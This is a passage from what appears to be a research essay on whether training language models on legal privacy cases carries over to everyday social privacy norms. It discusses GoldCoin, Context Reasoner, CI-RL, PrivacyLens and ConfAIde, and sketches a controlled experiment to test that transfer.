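A model trained on legal cases might also get better at everyday ones, because both require it to notice who is telling what to whom, and why. The published results for GoldCoin and Context Reasoner don't compare the models' judgments with what ordinary people would accept, so they don't directly test whether learning legal norms helps a model apply social ones.

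The indirect evidence is mixed. Context Reasoner's training helped it identify the sender, recipient and subject of a case, which is useful under any norms. But the training barely carried over from one set of GDPR cases to another, so there is little reason to expect it to have a large effect on how the model handles family secrets.

The benefits of CI-RL's training carried over to PrivacyLens, which shows that privacy training can transfer. But CI-RL didn't learn from a statute, so this result doesn't show that training on laws transfers too.

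PrivacyLens combines legal and social norms, drawing on privacy regulations, research literature and crowdsourcing, so a single score on it can't show whether a model is better at one kind than the other. Researchers could learn more by reporting results for each source separately, although norms from regulations and from ordinary people will often overlap.

Mireshghallah and colleagues' benchmark, ConfAIde, would be a better starting point for a direct test because it compares models with human judgments. One part uses 98 short scenarios, based on Martin and Nissenbaum's survey, that vary the type of information, who collects it and what it is used for. Models predict how far people would agree that each scenario meets their privacy expectations. Other parts use stories in which a character has to decide whether to reveal a secret. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.8 for how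 sensitive types of information are, but at only 0.1 for the stories, so a model that recognises health information as sensitive may still misjudge when to withhold it.

A researcher could train one copy of a model on legal cases and another on the same number of unrelated cases, to control for the effects of training in general. Both copies would then judge flows that people had already rated. Lawyers would sort the flows by whether the law permitted them, prohibited them or didn't apply.

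If the legally trained copy did better even where no law applied, it would have learned something useful about roles and purposes in general. If it improved only where law and opinion agree, it would probably have learned just the law. It might also do worse on flows that are lawful but unpopular, such as giving prescription records to the police. This is a real possibility because most of GoldCoin's training stories end with "permit".
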